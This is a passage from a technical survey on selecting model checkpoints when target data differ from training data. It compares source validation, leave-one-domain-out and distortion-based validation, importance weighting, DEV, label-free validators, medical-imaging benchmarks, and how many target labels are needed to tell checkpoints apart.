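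In the confirmation stage, the frozen rule beat source validation by 0.097 pp on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. This average weights the two datasets equally, and weighting the 14 targets equally changes it to −0.05 pp. The rule won on five targets and lost on nine. Effects on single targets ranged from −4.3 pp for one car to +2.7 pp for one camera location, and on 11 targets the winner changed with the random seed. There is no sign of a dependable gain, but the interval is too wide to show that the two rules are equally good.

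On all 14 targets, the rule worked as intended, choosing a setting with a better leave-one-domain-out score than source validation's choice. But on most targets, better scores on held-out source domains didn't lead to better accuracy.

Zaveri also found that the rule lost all six times it picked a setting ranked ninth or lower by source validation. A shortlist of eight would rule out those picks, but when Zaveri tried one on all four image datasets, it did 0.37 pp worse than source validation on average. None of the nine alternatives met the criteria Zaveri had set for a further test.

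### A high correlation can still miss the best setting

The development stage provides target accuracy for all 64 settings, so Zaveri could compare each score's ranking of the settings with their ranking by target accuracy. The last column is the average difference in target accuracy between the best setting and the one the score selected.

| Score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Average loss |
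|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.9 pp |
| Leave-one-domain-out, mean | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.1 pp |
| Leave-one-domain-out, mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.2 pp |

The mean leave-one-domain-out score had an average correlation of 0.82 with target accuracy, but choosing by it lost more than twice as much accuracy as choosing by source validation. It also lost more than choosing by the version with the standard deviation, which had a lower correlation on both datasets. As with source accuracy across many models, a score can have a high correlation because it ranks poor settings below good ones, even if it puts the best few in the wrong order.

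Zaveri suggests several reasons why the held-out domains didn't help. The differences between source domains may not resemble the shift to the target, the scores are noisy, and each inner model trains on one domain fewer than the final model. The lost domain is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On SVIRO it leaves eight of nine source domains, yet the rule won on only three of the ten cars. (Source validation already scored above 95% on seven of them, so there was little left to gain.)

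### Leaving out domains to choose a checkpoint

Liu and colleagues ran a test missing from Zaveri's study, using leave-one-domain-out validation to choose among the 51 checkpoints of a run with hyperparameters fixed. They did this with plain training and with VREx, which penalises differences in loss between source domains. Calibration error here is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. Each row averages 36 runs.

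| Training method and dataset | Accuracy, source validation | Accuracy, leave one domain out | Calibration error, source validation | Calibration error, leave one domain out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Office-Home | 65.8% | 65.8% | 11.7 pp | 9.3 pp |
| Plain, Terra Incognita | 46.2% | 46.2% | 32.3 pp | 28.6 pp |
| VREx, Office-Home | 57.6% | 57.2% | 13.7 pp | 12.4 pp |
| VREx, Terra Incognita | 40.5% | 39.9% | 26.2 pp | 22.4 pp |

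Accuracy fell by about 0.2 pp on average, while calibration error fell by 2.8 pp. Each training method needed 108 runs in addition to the 72 final ones. Those additional runs might be worthwhile for a developer who needs trustworthy probabilities, but not for one who cares only about accuracy.

Labelled data from several source domains can also help choose a model without extra training. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes a rule that combines classification error with a measure of how much a model's internal features differ between source domains. The rule selected better models than source validation did for seven of 12 training methods on PACS and eight of 12 on VLCS. Those counts are weak evidence, since by chance alone the rule would win at least seven of 12 comparisons 39% of the time. On Colored MNIST the rule was consistently better.

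### Making an artificial shift

A developer with only one source domain cannot hold out a whole domain for validation. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) proposes distorting the validation images instead. The method uses 76 transformations in ten groups, such as blur, colour, weather and geometric changes. It makes ten distorted copies of each validation image, using one random transformation from each group. The developer then picks the model with the highest accuracy on the distorted images.

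If the model trains with the same distortions used for validation, its validation score will be too high because those distortions are no longer new to it. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore train one model with half of the distortion groups and validate it on the other half, then train a second model with the halves swapped and average the two scores. The final model trains with all ten groups.

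When they used this score to choose among six training methods, the chosen model was 22.2 pp more accurate on PACS than the one chosen on undistorted images, and 7.3 pp more accurate on Mini-DomainNet, a subset of DomainNet. The models were trained on photographs, and the targets included paintings and sketches. Source validation did so badly on PACS partly because the validation task was too easy. Only 167 photographs are available for validation, and in another experiment seven variants tied for the best score. The larger size of the distorted set doesn't explain its advantage, because a distorted set of the original size also worked much better than the undistorted one.

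These gains provide little evidence about choosing checkpoints, because the six methods differed by more than 20 pp on the PACS targets, far more than the late checkpoints of one run usually do. One of the six was the researchers' own method, which trains on edge maps and so suits a shift from photographs to sketches. When Efthymiadis and colleagues used the distorted images only to tune the learning rate, the average gain was 0.7 pp. On NICO++, where the target images are photographs with different surroundings, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.2 pp.

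Choosing a checkpoint is more like tuning a learning rate than choosing a method, so a gain near 0.7 pp seems more likely than one near 22 pp. This study can't confirm that, because it used a fixed number of epochs. Testing it would only require running saved checkpoints on distorted copies of existing images.

### Choosing between near-ties by their probabilities

The rule that Liu and colleagues used to choose among near-tied checkpoints needs neither new domains nor distorted images. It has five steps, all on source validation data:

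1. Find the best source validation accuracy in the run.
2. Discard every checkpoint more than 0.5 pp below it.
3. For the remaining checkpoints, measure cross-entropy loss and class-wise calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies for each class.
4. Rescale each measure so that the best remaining checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
5. Give each checkpoint the larger of its two values, and keep the checkpoint with the smallest result.

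In this invented example, the best source accuracy is 84.0%:

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Loss | Calibration error | Rescaled loss | Rescaled calibration error | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 0.70 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 83.8% | 0.60 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 83.6% | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 83.2% | 0.45 | 2.5 | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |

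Source validation keeps checkpoint A, and the new rule keeps B. Checkpoint D has the best probabilities, but its accuracy is too low.

The accuracy limit is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints on Office-Home by class-wise calibration error alone, they selected the untrained network in 96% of runs, and average target accuracy was 1.9%. An untrained network that gives each of 65 classes a probability of about 1.5% is right about 1.5% of the time, so it is almost perfectly calibrated even though it is useless as a classifier.

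They set the 0.5 pp tolerance and picked the two measures on PACS, without looking at target results, then tested the rule on 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita. (They decided how to combine the two measures only later, but the alternatives gave similar results.) Compared with source validation, the average changes on the target were:

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.21 pp | −0.06 to +0.50 pp |
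| Calibration error (×100) | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Class-wise calibration error (×100) | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Cross-entropy loss | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

All three measures of the probabilities improved, but the interval for the change in accuracy includes zero. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat runs that share random seeds as independent. The improvement in calibration is small. Calibration error here is an average of squared differences between confidence and accuracy, so a fall from 5.9 to 5.7 means the typical difference fell from about 24.4 pp to 23.9 pp.

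Temperature scaling, a standard correction, lowers calibration error more than the reliability rule does. It divides a model's raw scores by a single number, fitted on source validation data, before converting them to probabilities, which changes the model's confidence but never its predicted class. In a separate comparison, it lowered the calibration error of the source-chosen checkpoints from 5.58 to 5.00, while the reliability rule alone lowered it only to 5.48. With temperature scaling, both rules ended at about 5.0, so a developer who already uses it has little to gain from the reliability rule.

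The rule probably reduces accuracy only slightly on average, because source accuracy barely predicts which near-tied checkpoint is best on target data. Among checkpoints within 0.5 pp of the best, the average rank correlation between source and target accuracy was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita. The reliability score predicted target reliability fairly well on Office-Home, with a correlation of 0.51, but only weakly on the other two datasets, where the correlation was about 0.1.

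Liu and colleagues gained more accuracy by averaging the parameters of several checkpoints than by choosing one. In a new set of 180 Office-Home runs, the averaged model reached 62.6% on the target, compared with 60.9% for source validation and 61.0% for the reliability rule. Averaging also required recomputing, on source training images, the statistics that the network uses to normalise its internal signals. Without that step, the averaged model's accuracy was 48.4%.

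## Can unlabelled target data replace the oracle?

Unlabelled target data can replace the oracle only if the developer knows what kind of shift to expect and the shift is not too large. When only the mix of inputs or classes changes, a developer can reweight source validation results to estimate target accuracy. In other cases developers rely on validators, rules that score checkpoints without target labels, but none has proved reliable across datasets.

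No validator can work for every target, even if it uses unlabelled target data. The earlier impossibility proof still applies because its two targets contain the same input and differ only in that input's label, so their unlabelled data are identical.

### Weighting source examples

Under covariate shift, a checkpoint has the same error rate ℓ(x) on each input x in both distributions, so

target error = Σ p_t(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_s(x) w(x) ℓ(x), where w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)

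The developer can therefore average errors on source validation examples, weighting each example by w(x). Suppose half of the source photographs were taken by day, but only a tenth of the target photographs were. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each night-time photograph gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In the earlier example, epoch 20 had error rates of 10% by day and 20% by night, so its weighted error is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 20% = 19%. Epoch 5 had error rates of 30% and 14%, so its weighted error is 15.6%. With weighted validation, the developer correctly keeps epoch 5 instead of epoch 20, the choice under ordinary source validation.

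No weight can make up for kinds of target input that the source lacks.

### Why the weights fail when the shift is large

Suppose the source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target distribution is the same but moved by δ standard deviations. The weight is then

w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2)

The weight averages 1 over the source, but its square averages exp(δ²). If a checkpoint's errors are unrelated to the weights, n weighted source examples are about as informative as n/exp(δ²) labelled target examples. The table applies this to 10,000 source examples and a checkpoint with 80% accuracy.

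| Shift, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Equivalent target examples | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.4 pp |
| 1 | 0.38 | 3,700 | 0.7 pp |
| 2 | 0.68 | 180 | 3.0 pp |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 | 36 pp |

When the shift is three standard deviations, only about 13 of the 10,000 source examples lie beyond the centre of the target, and the furthest few dominate the weighted average.

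A shift can be this severe without being large in any single feature. Moving 100 independent features by 0.3 standard deviations each has the same effect as moving one feature by 3 standard deviations. In the smartphone data, the total variation distance between body positions averaged at least 0.912. For the normal distributions above, a distance of 0.912 would correspond to a shift of 3.4 standard deviations, and 10,000 source examples would be worth less than one target example.

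### Deep embedded validation

You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed deep embedded validation (DEV) to make the weighted estimate less noisy. They first published it at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. DEV scores each candidate model in four steps:

1. Run the model on source and target examples and record its features, the internal signals from which it makes its predictions.
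2. Train a small classifier to tell source features from target features.
3. Turn the classifier's probabilities into weights. With equal numbers of source and target examples, a source example that looks 80% likely to come from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
4. Average the weighted losses on source validation examples, then correct for the fact that the weights in a finite sample rarely average exactly 1.

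The correction in step 4 is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that varies together with the estimate:

DEV score = mean(wℓ) + η [mean(w) − 1], where η = −Cov(wℓ, w)/Var(w)

If the sample contains too many heavily weighted examples, the weighted loss is probably too high, and the second term reduces it. This correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between wℓ and w.

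The correction alone isn't enough to make the method work under a large shift. For a checkpoint with a 20% error rate unrelated to the weights, it reduces the variance by 14% at a shift of one standard deviation and by 20% at two or three. The figures in the table of equivalent examples already include this correction.

Using features instead of inputs can help much more, because adaptation methods try to bring the source and target features closer together. If adaptation reduced a shift from three standard deviations to one, 10,000 source examples would be worth 3,700 target examples instead of one. You and colleagues tested the method on three image benchmarks, with a different adaptation method for each:

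| Selection rule | VisDA (rendered images to photographs) | Office-31 (office objects) | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 66.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
| Weights from a fixed pretrained network | 54.7% | 83.7% | Not tested |
| DEV without the control variate | 70.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DEV | 72.4% | 87.8% | 94.2% |
| Oracle | 72.6% | 88.2% | 94.5% |

DEV came within 0.5 pp of the oracle on all three. On VisDA, most of its advantage over the fixed weights came from the adapted features. But the candidates were a small set of hyperparameter settings, not the checkpoints of one run.

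The estimate is unbiased, as Kaichao You and colleagues claim, only if the relation between features and labels is the same in both domains. The covariate shift assumption guarantees this for inputs but not for features. Take the earlier case in which half of the source images and 90% of the target images are cats. Suppose domain alignment makes the two feature distributions match perfectly, and the model labels every source image correctly. All the weights are then 1, so DEV's error estimate is zero. But because the features match, the model labels half of the target images as dogs, when only a tenth are, so its target accuracy is at most 60%.

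### Reweighting for new class proportions

Under label shift, each checkpoint keeps its recall for every class, so the developer needs to estimate only the new class proportions. The method by Lipton and colleagues, which one of RLSbench's corrections also uses, does this with a confusion matrix. Let C_ij be the share of class j's source validation examples that the classifier labels as class i, let μ_i be the share of unlabelled target examples that it labels as class i, and let q_j be the unknown share of class j in the target. Then

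μ = Cq, so q = C⁻¹μ

Take the earlier checkpoints from epoch 20, with recalls of 0.90 and 0.80, and epoch 40, with recalls of 0.94 and 0.70. If the first class makes up 90% of the target, epoch 20 labels 83% of the target examples as that class. The developer sees only the 83%, and solving 0.90q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.83 gives q = 0.9. The next step is to reweight the recalls:

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy (equal classes) | Weighted score (90% first class) |
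|---|---|---|
| Epoch 20 | 85.0% | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 89.0% |
| Epoch 40 | 82.0% | 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 91.6% |

The weighted score picks epoch 40, as the oracle would, and removes a gap of 2.6 pp. The estimated class share could be well off without changing this choice, since epoch 40 is better whenever the first class makes up more than 71% of the target. With 1,000 target examples, the standard error of the estimated share is only about 1.7 pp, ignoring errors in the measured recalls.

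The estimate of q is much less stable for a weak classifier, because solving the equation means dividing by the sum of the two recalls minus one. This divisor is 0.70 for epoch 20. For a classifier with recalls of 0.55 and 0.50, the divisor is 0.05, so an error of 1 pp in the share of predictions becomes an error of 20 pp in q.

If p(x|y) changes too, the method can pick the wrong checkpoint without warning. Suppose that on the target, epoch 40's recalls fall from 0.94 and 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.34. It then labels 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.1 = 87.6% of the examples as the first class, the same share as with its old recalls. The estimate of q stays at 90% and the weighted score stays at 91.6%, but the true accuracy is 84.4%. If epoch 20's recalls haven't changed, choosing epoch 40 instead of epoch 20 lowers target accuracy by 4.6 pp.

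Each checkpoint gives its own estimate of the same q, which allows a partial check for pure label shift. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, the shift can't be pure label shift. In this example they agree, so passing the check doesn't prove that the shift is pure label shift.

### Scores based on predictions and features

Other validators don't estimate target accuracy at all. They look for properties that accurate models often have.

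Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a prediction that gives class j probability p_j, the entropy is −Σ p_j ln p_j, which is zero when the prediction is certain. The entropy validator keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average entropy on the target data. A checkpoint that assigns every example to the same class with complete confidence therefore gets the best possible score, zero.

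Information maximisation tries to prevent this by also rewarding variety:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy. A model that always predicts the same class now scores zero. But the score assumes that the target classes are about equally common, and it can prefer a bad model when they aren't. Here are three invented models that are always certain, tested on a target where 90% of examples belong to class 0:

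| Predictions | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | Information maximisation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always class 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Half class 0, half class 1, with as few errors as possible | 60% | 0 | 0.69 |

Entropy can't distinguish the models, and information maximisation picks the worst of them. It also gives the same score to a model that swaps the names of the two classes and is wrong every time.

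Soft neighbourhood density (SND) is computed from features instead of predictions. It measures how similar each target example's features are to those of the other examples, and is high when each example has many close neighbours. A high score can mean that the features form neat clusters, one for each class, but a model that maps every example to the same point also scores highly.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) proposed ClassAMI in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. It clusters the features and measures how well the clusters match the model's predicted classes. If the clusters and the predictions both follow the type of scanner rather than the disease, the score will be high and the accuracy low.

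### Stopping when the activations diverge

These scores rate each checkpoint on its own. Activation-based early stopping, introduced by Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, instead follows the whole trajectory and needs only a handful of unlabelled target examples. They tested it on few-shot classification, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from very few examples. Each target task had five classes with one labelled image per class. The stopping rule used the five images from one such task without their labels:

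1. Run the five target images and some source validation images through every checkpoint.
2. Summarise the activations (the outputs of the network's units) in each layer with four numbers, which are averages of the activations, of their squares and of their products.
3. Follow each number over training, once for the source and once for the target.
4. Find the layer and the number for which the two curves move most strongly in opposite directions before the best source checkpoint.
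5. Keep the checkpoint at which they begin to diverge.

The reasoning is that the network first learns things that are useful on both distributions, so its activations on source and target data change in similar ways. Once it starts to learn things that help only on the source, the two sets of activations should begin to diverge.

Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Coherence*, generalised the rule. They score each possible stopping point by multiplying the correlation between the source and target curves before that point by the share of training before it, then subtracting the same product for the training after it. If the correlation is 0.9 over the first 60% of training and −0.8 over the rest, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × (−0.8) = 0.86. They choose the stopping point with the highest score. In very deep networks, they average the stopping points of all layers, giving more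 weight to layers with stronger divergence.

The few-shot results compare checkpoints within a run, so they measure the selection gap directly. The table averages accuracy over many pairs of source and target datasets, for three training methods.

| Training method | Source validation | Neural coherence | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 39.0% | 40.5% | 41.1% | 71% |
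| Prototypical networks | 36.9% | 37.4% | 38.1% | 38% |
| Matching networks | 41.8% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 22% |

Both papers report that the method closes 47.8% of the gap on average, so the later figure appears to come from the same experiments rather than from a replication. When source validation reached at least 95% of the oracle's accuracy, the method closed only 14.5% of the gap, but there was little left to gain.

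The rule assumes that the best checkpoint for the target never comes after the best one for the source. This fits the smartphone experiments, where the oracle consistently stopped earlier. It would have failed on COGS and the grammar tasks, where target accuracy improved late. The activations can also diverge for harmless reasons. If the network becomes more sensitive to brightness and the target images are darker, the curves may separate even though the predictions don't change, and the rule would stop training too early.

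### What the first large benchmarks found

Researchers often used the oracle without saying so. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. The code for 33 of these 35 used at least some target labels to select models. Six papers reported using DEV or one of two other label-free rules, but the code for five of them used the oracle.

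They then tested three validators on 11 image tasks, choosing among all the algorithms, hyperparameter settings and checkpoints together. The table averages their results over the tasks. The third column includes only models that kept at least 98% of the source accuracy they had before adaptation.

| Validator | Accuracy, all models | Accuracy, models with good source accuracy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
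| Information maximisation | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| SND | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |

On every task, SND chose a model that was no better than guessing, even after the filter had removed models with low source accuracy. DEV did the same without the filter. DEV's score has no upper or lower limit, because calculating η involves dividing by the variance of the weights, which can be close to zero. Its near-perfect results in 2019 therefore didn't hold for a much larger pool of candidates, where a single faulty score is enough to select a useless model.

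The 2022 benchmark by Musgrave and colleagues covered 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms on 31 tasks. They used the known target labels to identify the most reliable validator for each algorithm. Even so, the models these validators selected were on average 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points less accurate than those the oracle selected, depending on the algorithm. For six of the ten algorithms, the best validator was source accuracy.

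Source accuracy ranked most checkpoints correctly on DomainNet126, a set of 12 tasks with photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. However, it ranked the starting model, which had trained only on the source, first, so all six algorithms ended up with the accuracy they had before adaptation. For one of them, DANN, that was 50.3% on average, compared with 57.2% for the oracle.

These benchmarks are several years old, and later validators may do better. A study from August 2026 tested more validators on medical images.

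### Eleven medical scenarios

Xiong and colleagues trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans (five scenarios), pneumonia on chest X-rays (four) and glaucoma on eye images (two). In each scenario, the source and target came from different datasets or from different kinds of eye scan. They used ten adaptation algorithms, two of them designed for medical images, and 13 validators, including source validation. They trained each algorithm at three adaptation strengths and saved 50 checkpoints per run. With repeats, this came to over 80,000 models.

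They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the two classes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The oracle averaged 84.5%. The best validator in each scenario averaged 78.2%, a gap of 6.4 pp before rounding. The largest gap was 10.6 pp, on the X-rays of children, where three other network architectures had gaps of between 6.1 and 8.3 pp. (As explained earlier, luck may account for a large part of the gap on brain scans.)

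These gaps are smaller than a hospital should expect, because identifying the best validator in each scenario takes target labels. A hospital would have to settle on one validator in advance. Averaging the published results for the nine brain and chest scenarios shows what this costs:

| How the model was chosen | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 88.5% |
| Best validator in each scenario, known only in hindsight | 81.9% |
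| ClassAMI | 78.8% |
| DEV with normalised weights | 77.6% |
| Source validation | 77.0% |
| Information maximisation | 76.8% |
| DEV | 76.5% |
| Importance-weighted validation | 73.4% |
| Entropy | 55.5% |

ClassAMI had the highest average of the 13 validators, but it was 9.8 pp below the oracle. Its lead over source validation depends on a single scenario, in which it chose a model with 74.9% accuracy and source validation chose one with 54.7%. Without that scenario, ClassAMI is slightly worse than source validation. In four of the nine scenarios, entropy chose a model with exactly 50.0% accuracy, which a model would score by confidently giving every patient the same diagnosis.

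The same tables cast doubt on how much the adaptation itself would help in practice. If the hospital had skipped adaptation, trained only on source data and used source validation to choose a checkpoint, it would have averaged 77.1%. That is as good as using source validation on the whole pool of adapted models, and within 2 pp of ClassAMI. Under the oracle, source-only training averaged 84.0% and the full pool 88.5%, so adaptation seemed to add 4.5 pp. (Some of that advantage comes from having more candidates.)

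In these source-only results, which come from plain training on medical images, the oracle's checkpoint was on average 6.9 pp more accurate than the one chosen by source validation, though some of that gap may again be due to luck.

### Why no validator was reliable

Xiong and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each validator's scores and target accuracy. For source validation, the average within-algorithm correlation was 0.68 in one brain scenario but 0.07 in one chest scenario. In one eye scenario, a validator that rewards confident and varied predictions had a correlation of 0.88 for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. Testing this validator only on the first algorithm would not have revealed that it tended to score the second algorithm's less accurate checkpoints higher.

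Comparing checkpoints from different algorithms seemed even harder. In one brain scenario, source validation had a correlation of 0.57 within a single algorithm but −0.04 across all of them. Part of this drop may be because the second comparison included only the ten checkpoints from each algorithm that the validator scored highest. As the earlier comparison of many models with one run showed, a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation even if the score is no worse. But a developer has to choose from the top of the ranking, so the lower figure is more relevant.

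They call the gap "structural" because none of the 13 validators they tested was reliable in every scenario. That description is fair for these 13, but the results don't rule out a better validator for the shifts that hospitals usually face.

### Combining the choices

Since no single validator was reliable, Xiong and colleagues also tried combining them all. They had each validator choose one checkpoint from each algorithm, then averaged the predictions of the chosen checkpoints. This ensemble used no target labels, yet it averaged 78.0% over the 11 scenarios, almost the same as the best validator in hindsight. It beat that validator in eight scenarios and came within 1.1 pp of the oracle in one of the eye scenarios.

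In one chest X-ray scenario, the ensemble scored 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best validator. Most validators had selected poor models there, some worse than guessing, and averaging can't correct mistakes that most of the models share. Over the other ten scenarios, the ensemble averaged 80.3% and the best validator 78.5%. A hospital without target labels couldn't tell whether the ensemble would score higher or lower than the best validator.

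The ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because the hospital would have to train every algorithm at several settings and then run up to about 100 models on each image. The hospital could instead use a small number of target labels, but then the selection would no longer be label-free.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some methods try to predict how accurate a model will be on the target, which is a different problem from choosing a checkpoint. Agreement-on-the-line, the method of Baek and colleagues, compares the answers of several networks. Two networks agree on an example if they give it the same label, and measuring this doesn't require knowing the right answer. Baek and colleagues found that when the source and target accuracies of neural networks fall on a line after the probit transformation, the agreement rates of pairs of networks fall on nearly the same line. A developer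 can therefore estimate the line without target labels:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on source validation data and on unlabelled target data.
2. Apply the probit transformation to these rates and fit a line.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, accuracy probably doesn't follow one either.
4. Use the line to convert a network's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

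Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of source examples agree on 81.5% of target examples, and pairs that agree on 95% of source examples agree on 87.5%. These rates fall on the line with a slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, so a network with 93% source accuracy should score about 84.9% on the target.

This estimate can warn a developer about a large accuracy drop, but it can't reduce the selection gap. Because the line rises, checkpoints with higher source accuracy always get higher predicted target accuracy, so the checkpoint with the best prediction is the one that source validation would have chosen. In the earlier example of a large network whose target accuracy fell from 74% to 70% between epochs 20 and 80, epoch 80 would still have the highest predicted accuracy. Baek and colleagues also describe a version that uses each pair's agreement separately, which can rank the checkpoints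 differently.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels. It uses a shared set of trained models because earlier papers had tested such methods under inconsistent conditions. A method that does well on this kind of benchmark isn't necessarily good at choosing checkpoints. If its estimates are within 3 pp of the true accuracy, a hospital can use them to judge whether a model's accuracy is closer to 60% or 90%, but they can't reliably rank two checkpoints that differ by 1 pp unless the errors are nearly the same for both.

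## How should a model meant for shifted data be selected and reported?

A hundred labelled target examples are usually enough to tell apart two checkpoints whose accuracy differs by 8 percentage points, but not two that differ by 2. A report on the chosen model should lead with the target accuracy of the checkpoint that source validation picks, because most users have no target labels and would get that checkpoint. It should give the oracle's accuracy alongside, labelled as such.

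### How many labels does it take to compare two checkpoints?

Suppose a developer runs two checkpoints on the same n labelled target examples. Let d again be the share of examples that exactly one checkpoint gets right, and let δ be the difference in accuracy. Each example adds +1, −1 or 0 to the count, so the variance per example is d − δ², and the standard error of the difference is √((d − δ²)/n). The difference is at the edge of 95% significance when it equals 1.96 standard errors, which gives

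n = 1.96² (d − δ²)/δ²

The table uses differences of 2 and 8 pp, roughly the gaps Garg and colleagues measured on images and tabular data, respectively. The values of d are assumptions.

| Difference in accuracy | Examples only one checkpoint gets right | Labels at the edge of significance | Labels for an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 10% | 960 | 1,950 |
| 8 pp | 15% | 90 | 180 |

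With the number of labels in the third column, a true difference of that size reaches significance only about half the time, so the last column lists twice as many. Testing both checkpoints on the same examples requires far less labeling. If the developer tested each checkpoint on its own random sample, a 2 pp difference near 80% accuracy would need about 3,000 labels per checkpoint to reach significance.

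A developer who has to keep one of the two anyway doesn't need significance, only a better chance of keeping the right one:

| Labels | Chance of keeping the better checkpoint, 2 pp apart | Chance, 8 pp apart |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 85% |
| 100 | 74% | 98% |
| 400 | 90% | Over 99% |

With 100 labels and two checkpoints whose accuracies differ by 2 pp, the worse checkpoint is chosen about a quarter of the time. The average loss is therefore 0.5 pp, compared with 1 pp for choosing at random.

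On a two-class task, the developer can skip most of the labelling. Whenever the checkpoints disagree, exactly one of them is right, so only those examples, about 96 of the 960, need labels. With more than two classes, both answers may be wrong, and the saving is smaller.

Comparing more checkpoints takes more labels, because one of them may look better by chance. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the allowed false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. Comparing the source-chosen checkpoint with 49 others would then take about 2,700 labels to detect a 2 pp difference and 240 to detect an 8 pp one. The correction is conservative because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their mistakes. Comparing the source-chosen checkpoint with only four widely spaced alternatives would reduce the 2,700 labels to about 1,550.

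### What small budgets achieved in experiments

Chen and Ritter (2020), in *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried choosing with 100 target-language examples. They used multilingual BERT, so the scores themselves are history. For each task they fine-tuned 240 models on English, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the random seed, and kept 60 of them as candidates. The table gives the average change in score compared with choosing on English validation data. The score is accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and F1 for the rest. (F1 combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of true items it finds.)

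| Task | Languages | 100 target examples | Full target validation set | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 15 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Question answering | 6 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Relations between entities | 2 | −0.5 | +3.6 | +3.3 |
| Roles in events | 2 | +0.8 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Names, widely used languages | 4 | −1.1 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Names, low-resource languages | 8 | +7.1 | +7.1 | +4.7 |

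On two of the six tasks, choosing with 100 target examples was worse than using no target labels. For German names, the model chosen on 100 sentences scored 66.7, compared with 69.9 for the one chosen on English and 72.1 for the one chosen on the full German set. Chen and Ritter suggest that 100 examples are too few for relations because most of them contain no relation and a random sample may miss some of the 18 categories. In the low-resource languages, where the full set had only 100 examples, the candidates must have differed much more, since the score in Maori rose from 28.2 to 55.6.

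The last column shows results for a selector that uses no labels in the target language. Chen and Ritter used labelled data in other languages to train it to rank models from the models' internal representations of unlabelled text. It beat selection with the 100 labels on five of the six tasks, but training it requires 120 additional fine-tuned models.

Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test in their 11 medical scenarios, choosing among the roughly 1,500 checkpoints of all the adaptation algorithms. They labelled 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 brain scans, or between 1% and 5% of the target data for the other scans, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. They repeated each budget ten times with different random samples. Average balanced accuracy over all the scenarios rose from 74.8% with the smallest budget to 76.5%, 78.0%, 78.7% and finally 79.5%. Averaging their published results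 by type of scan shows where the labels helped:

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Brain | Chest | Eye | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest budget (5 scans or 1%) | 79.0% | 77.2% | 59.7% | 74.8% |
| Largest budget (25 scans or 5%) | 84.6% | 81.2% | 63.5% | 79.5% |
| Best validator, known only in hindsight | 85.2% | 77.8% | 61.4% | 78.2% |
| Oracle | 92.5% | 83.6% | 66.5% | 84.5% |

Across the nine brain and chest scenarios, the largest label budget averaged 83.1%, compared with 77.0% for source validation and 78.8% for ClassAMI, the best single validator. Using the labels improved on source validation by about 6 percentage points but fell 5.4 points short of the oracle. ClassAMI is a demanding comparison because it was identified as the best validator in hindsight.

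Five labeled scans are too few to choose among 1,500 candidates. A checkpoint with 80% accuracy has a one-in-three chance of getting all five right, so hundreds of checkpoints may tie for the top score. Shortlisting checkpoints by source accuracy first would leave fewer to compare on the labeled scans, though Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

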